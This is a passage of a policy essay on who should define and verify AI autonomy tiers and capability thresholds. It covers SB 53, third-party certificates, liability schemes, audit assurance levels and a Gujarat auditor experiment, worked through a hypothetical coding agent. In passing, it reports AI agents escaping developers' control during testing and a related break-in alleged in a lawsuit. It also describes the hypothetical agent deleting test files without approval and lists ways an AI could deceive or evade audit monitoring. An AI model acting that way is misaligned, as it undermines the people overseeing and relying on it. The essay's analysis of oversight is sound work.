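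SB 53 also makes it riskier for companies to be precise. Its ban on false or misleading statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the penalty for breaking a framework has no such exception. A company that sets an exact threshold and misses it through an honest mistake could therefore be fined, with the amount depending on the severity of the violation. Legislators could reduce the incentive to be vague by extending the exception to companies that publish measurable thresholds and promptly correct their mistakes.

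Northgate could also change the rule. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework. If Northgate raised its threshold from 40 attacks to 45 on 1 March, its engineers might use the model without monitoring for most of the month before anyone outside heard about the change. The state could argue that Northgate had to follow the published version until it published the new one, but the Act doesn't settle the point.

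### Reasons to be precise anyway

A clear rule also protects a company that follows it. If the model had completed only 37 attacks, Northgate could end an investigation by showing the score. With the vague rule, it would have to argue about what "significant" means, as OpenAI had to argue about its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Publishing frameworks lets critics compare them and ask why one company sets a numerical threshold and another doesn't. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but SB 53 requires them to explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. A regulator who suspected that a vague published threshold had a precise internal version would know to ask for the unredacted text.

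Employees could be even more useful, because those who drafted a framework know whether its vague wording was deliberate. SB 53 protects staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own.

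This protection is weaker when the framework is vague, because an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. An employee can more easily report that a model scored 43 and nobody monitored it than that its oversight seemed inappropriate.

The rule against misleading statements is similarly weak against vague claims. Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2" was specific enough for METR to dispute. If the company had written only that the acceleration was "manageable", METR would have had little to check. But the rule does make it risky for a company to claim it followed its framework when its staff know it didn't.

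For a company that expects close scrutiny, these pressures together probably outweigh a $1 million fine. They are weaker for a company with loyal employees and few critics.

### No ruling on a threshold yet

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on what a developer's threshold means. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, and the case could eventually produce such a ruling. But the cover of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. A court could decide both claims without deciding whether any model had reached the High or Critical threshold.

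The complaint is still a warning to companies that rely on vague wording. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising "robust monitoring" and secure test environments, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state is suing over the promise of "robust" monitoring even though the word is as vague as anything in the labs' frameworks. The nuisance claim depends even less on wording, because it concerns the danger OpenAI allegedly created.

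According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents. Johnson (2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. If a court agrees, the case would show how hard it is for even a state with subpoena powers to check a developer's judgement.

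### Could a public body take over?

None of the three American states with frontier AI laws has given a public body the power to set the thresholds. Illinois's law on safety frameworks and incident reports takes effect in 2027. In New York, Governor Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). That would regulate how companies control their models, but companies could still decide which models were dangerous.

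Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by early November 2026. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The bill would move much of the verification, and possibly some of the definitions, to a public body. It will expire if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

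The White House is trying to limit state AI laws. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law-firm analysis from April, explains that President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". In his policy framework, he also asks Congress to override state rules on AI development. If Congress did so without replacing those rules, OpenAI and Anthropic would still define their own thresholds, but neither state could fine them for ignoring those thresholds.

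## What would change if a third party defined the tiers?

California, New York and the EU leave developers to write their own capability thresholds, and no law requires Northgate to use anyone else's autonomy scale. A university, an insurer or a public agency could write the tiers instead. A standards committee is only partly a third party, because many of its members work for vendors.

### Comparable tiers and stable wording

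Northgate's coding agent is Level 3 or Level 4, depending on which scale the company cites. If all vendors used one outside scale, the bank could compare Northgate's agent directly with a competitor's.

Having a third party write the tiers wouldn't be enough to give vendors a common scale. Three of the eight scales for agents came mainly from universities and think tanks, and those three don't match each other either. Vendors would have to agree on one scale, or a regulator or a group of large buyers would have to choose it for them. Companies could still apply that scale differently, just as some gave NHTSA the wrong SAE level in their crash reports.

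A third party that defined the tiers could also stop a company from rewriting one just before a release. Anthropic raised its research threshold without needing anyone else's agreement, and SB 53 only requires developers to publish and justify such a change within 30 days.

However, Anthropic had good reasons for that revision, and a ban on changes would have kept a worse threshold in place. Outside authors also give in to pressure. California's DMV changed its definitions of remote drivers and remote assistants after the industry objected, but it published its reasons. A company could still influence an outside author, but it would have to make its case to someone who could refuse.

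### Buyers, insurers, courts and advertising

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for outside audits of the leading AI developers, and much of their argument also applies to tiers defined by a third party. A bank or government agency could rely on a shared assessment instead of investigating every product itself. Some insurers exclude harm from AI because they can't estimate the risk, and standard information would help them price it. A buyer that was sued could show that it had consulted a recognised assessment before the harm occurred, as evidence of reasonable care.

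An autonomy tier would supply only part of that information. An insurer also needs to know whether Northgate's agent can reach the payment system and whether the bank has changed the settings since the assessment. A court might reasonably give little weight to a certificate for a version of the agent the bank no longer runs.

Third-party definitions would make advertising easier to check. If Northgate writes the scale, its claim to be at Level 3 is hard to disprove, because Northgate decides what Level 3 means. A competitor could test the claim against a scale written by someone else. But Tesla advertised "Full Self-Driving" for years even though J3016 clearly defined the levels, and changed the name only when a state regulator forced it to. A vendor can also avoid the levels by advertising its agent with a term that no scale uses, such as "self-managing".

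### The costs of outside definition

Third-party definitions are slow to change. SAE took five years to replace the 2021 edition of J3016, and American regulators still use the old one. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AISI plans to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", so formal standards are some way off even under its plan.

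Companies can also be slow to correct their own definitions. OpenAI acknowledged in February 2026 that its safeguards table was ambiguous, but was still using the same text in September. Slow revision is a stronger objection to a third party setting capability thresholds than to it defining autonomy tiers, because "asks a person before merging" will mean much the same in five years and "as useful as a mid-career engineer" may not.

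Expertise is scarce outside the labs. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would assess. The paper recommends that nobody who owns such shares lead an audit, and that recent employees help only if there aren't enough other people, and then only on narrow technical questions.

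Large firms could capture the process, because they can lend the most engineers to a committee and can most easily afford to meet its requirements. Brundage and colleagues accept that a small start-up might abandon a product if it couldn't manage even a basic audit. A strict scale could therefore protect the biggest vendors from competition, even if nobody intended that.

Vendors would also design products to fall just below a tier boundary. Northgate could add a single approval screen for 50 changes at once and claim the lower level. It could do the same under its own scale, but moving the boundary would be easier. A good rule should encourage vendors to redesign their products, provided that the approval is real. Whoever writes the tiers would have to specify how much a person must be able to see and reject.

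The most serious drawback is false reassurance. Buyers expect a vendor to praise its own product, but they may stop asking questions when they see an independent certificate. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about leaving too much of certification to the manufacturer. A certificate for Northgate's agent could do more harm than Northgate's own label if the tester had just accepted the company's account.

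### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose an *autonomy certificate*, a digital document that records the highest level at which an agent may operate. It applies to a particular model with specific prompts and tools in a specific environment. Other developers and their agents could read the certificate, which would help people combine agents from different companies. For example, a team of only Level 1 agents would get nothing done because each would be waiting for instructions.

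To get a certificate, the developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent stays at or below a certain level. Feng and colleagues base the idea on safety cases, which set out objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence and the conditions in which the argument holds. Northgate's case for Level 4 might run as follows:

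- Objective: the agent never merges a change without a person's approval.
- Argument: the bank's system accepts merges only from a reviewer's account, which the agent can't use.
- Evidence: the account permissions and the logs of several hundred merges.
- Scope: this version of the agent, with its current tools, working on the bank's code.

The issuer then runs private tests, so Northgate can't train the agent on them. If the agent passes, the issuer grants the certificate; otherwise, it asks Northgate for a better agent or a better case.

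In Feng and colleagues' proposal, the issuer tests whether the agent meets the objectives in the developer's own case. Northgate could include an objective about merging but none about deleting test files. An alert issuer would reject that case as incomplete, but a busy one might test only the objectives Northgate listed. The issuer should therefore publish a minimum list of objectives for each level.

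A certificate is no longer valid if the agent's specifications or environment change. Feng and colleagues give the examples of a new tool that can alter a database and a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer must then apply again, though a minor update could get a quicker review.

This would be a good safeguard if developers made all the changes, but at the bank an administrator turns off the approvals, and Northgate may not find out. Brundage and colleagues suggest "live certification" for their audits, in which a certificate is downgraded as soon as its conditions stop holding. Northgate could build a version of this into its product, so that turning off approvals also removed the certificate from the agent's records. Deciding which smaller changes should have the same effect would be harder. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus on how large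 a change should trigger a new review.

### Liability that follows control

Soder and colleagues attach consequences to the levels through the law on compensation for harm. Under the usual rule, negligence, an injured person must show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Courts would use an agent's level to judge how much control each party had, and therefore how much care to expect from that party. Where responsibility moved to the developers, courts could hold two companies jointly responsible, the one that made the model and the one that built the agent around it, so a victim wouldn't have to work out which of them made the mistake.

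Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay even if it was careful. Soder and colleagues think this might suit Level 5 agents, which have very open-ended access and give users few chances to intervene. Level 4 would depend on checks such as approval for plans and transactions. They expect the difference to encourage developers to build Level 3 or 4 agents with real control points. Vendors would then design products to stay under a boundary, but this would benefit safety.

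If courts applied the scheme mechanically, the bank could reduce its own liability by removing the last human check. Turning off approvals raises the agent's level, which moves responsibility towards Northgate. Soder and colleagues anticipate this kind of carelessness and want neither side to be "fully off the hook". A court would therefore need to consider who chose the settings as well as which level the agent had reached.

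The British law that inspired the proposal avoids part of this problem by requiring authorisation for self-driving vehicles. Agents don't need authorisation, so Soder and colleagues expect users to take more care in choosing them. They also ask whether Level 5 agents should need authorisation for some high-risk uses. The British rules were still untested when they published the brief in April 2025, because Britain had no such vehicles on its roads.

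### Levels of confidence in an audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which measure how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about a developer. They don't measure how freely an agent acts, so a Level 4 audit need not involve a Level 4 agent. The lead author works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes this kind of auditing, and several contributors work for groups that evaluate or insure AI. Those groups could gain from the proposal, though it would also impose much stricter rules on auditors.

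| Assurance level | Typical length | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas it didn't sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
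| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first Level 1 audits. The dates for the top two levels assumed heavy investment soon after publication.

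Access has since improved, at least on paper. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, notes that the chief executives of leading AI companies have committed to hosting outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. GovAI recommends that the assessors work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a sensible caution, since assessors with this access can still ask the wrong questions.

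Even a perfect audit wouldn't fix a bad definition. Auditors would check a company against its own policies, the law and industry practice. If the company had promised only "appropriate oversight", a Level 4 audit could establish with great confidence that it had kept its promise, even though the promise meant almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards.

They want private auditors to do most of the auditing under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. A supervisory body would set standards for auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. American financial auditors have had a similar supervisor since the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

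### Who chooses and pays the checker?

An auditor that depends on a company for work has a reason to please it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of removing that dependence. The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions.

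Under the normal system, each plant chose and paid its auditor. Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost around $800, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
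- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate about $700.

The researchers also sent engineers to plants under the normal system to check the audits' accuracy. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, with 73% just below it. The engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of the readings as compliant.

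The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing better firms. Some false reporting continued, with auditors under the new rules placing 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' checks.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings varied). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also accounted for part of the average reduction, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1% of readings were capped.

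The experiment can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. The timing suggests that paying for accuracy helped, since reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began. According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, the regulator was responding by changing its rules to make audits independent.

The failure of the old system may be the most useful result for autonomy tiers. A public body had set the pollution limits and outside firms had done the checking, yet many of the reports were false. Third-party limits and nominally independent testing weren't enough to ensure accurate reports while each plant could choose a lenient auditor. The experiment doesn't show who should write the limits, because both groups of plants faced the same ones.

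Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries, and AI differs in several ways. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant, but a company may have updated its agent by then. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity or water, and had done so to about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. Random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors, and there aren't yet enough for the leading labs. It may suit companies like Northgate better, because there are many more such companies and testing a coding agent takes less specialised knowledge than auditing a whole AI lab.

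The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. The Federation argues that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on tests by the companies themselves or by outside firms they select. "Entirely" is too strong, since Britain's AISI, a public body, also tests the models. But the proposal does address the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment exposed. Brundage and colleagues list other possible funding sources, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well these work.

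### One agent under four arrangements

Suppose Northgate wants to sell its coding agent as Level 3, meaning it works alone but gets approval for "consequential" changes. The agent asks before merging code but sometimes deletes test files without asking. A bank then buys the agent and turns off most of the approval requirements.

| Arrangement | Defines the level | Assigns it | Verifies it | What follows |
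|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor alone | Northgate | Northgate | Nobody | Ordinary contract and advertising law |
| Standards body and vendor | A committee | Northgate | Nobody | Ordinary contract and advertising law |
| Third party | A nonprofit institute | The institute, after Northgate applies | The institute | A voluntary certificate |
| Regulator | The regulator | The regulator, after Northgate applies | The regulator | Legal duties |

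**The vendor defines the tiers and rates its own product.** Northgate decides that deleting a test file isn't consequential, so its Level 3 label is correct under its own scale. If customers complain about some other change, Northgate can exclude that too in the next version. The bank can negotiate its own definition in the contract, but only if it knows to ask.

**A standards body defines the tiers and the vendor assigns them.** The committee decides that deleting any shared file is consequential. Northgate is now supposed to change the agent or label it Level 4, but it could keep the Level 3 label and call the deletions bugs, arguing that it designed the agent to ask first. Nobody tests the agent before the sale, but a bank that finds an unapproved deletion in its logs can now show that the product doesn't fit the committee's definition. If the committee copied SAE's rule on design intent,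 that evidence might not be enough to prove the label wrong.

**A third party defines and verifies.** The institute gives the agent 300 bugs to fix, finds 14 unapproved deletions and refuses to certify it. Northgate then stops the agent from deleting files without a reviewer's account, and the agent passes the second test. This is the first arrangement in which someone finds the problem before the bank does. Northgate could still sell the original version without a certificate, or look for a more lenient institute. When the bank turns off the approvals, the certificate no longer applies, but the bank doesn't have to tell anyone.

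**A regulator defines the tiers, verifies each agent's level and attaches duties to it.** Northgate can't sell the agent to banks without an official level, and it can't pick a lenient tester because the regulator chooses the tester. A bank that turns off approvals must register the agent at Level 4 and report serious incidents. This gives Northgate more reason to keep the agent officially at Level 3, perhaps by letting one click approve a whole day's changes. The regulator then has to decide whether that click counts as approval.

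The regulator's choices may also matter outside its territory. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's decisions on implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. A definition could spread this way whether it is good or bad. If the regulator forgot to count changes to security settings as consequential, Northgate and all its competitors could let their agents make those changes without asking until someone amended the rule.
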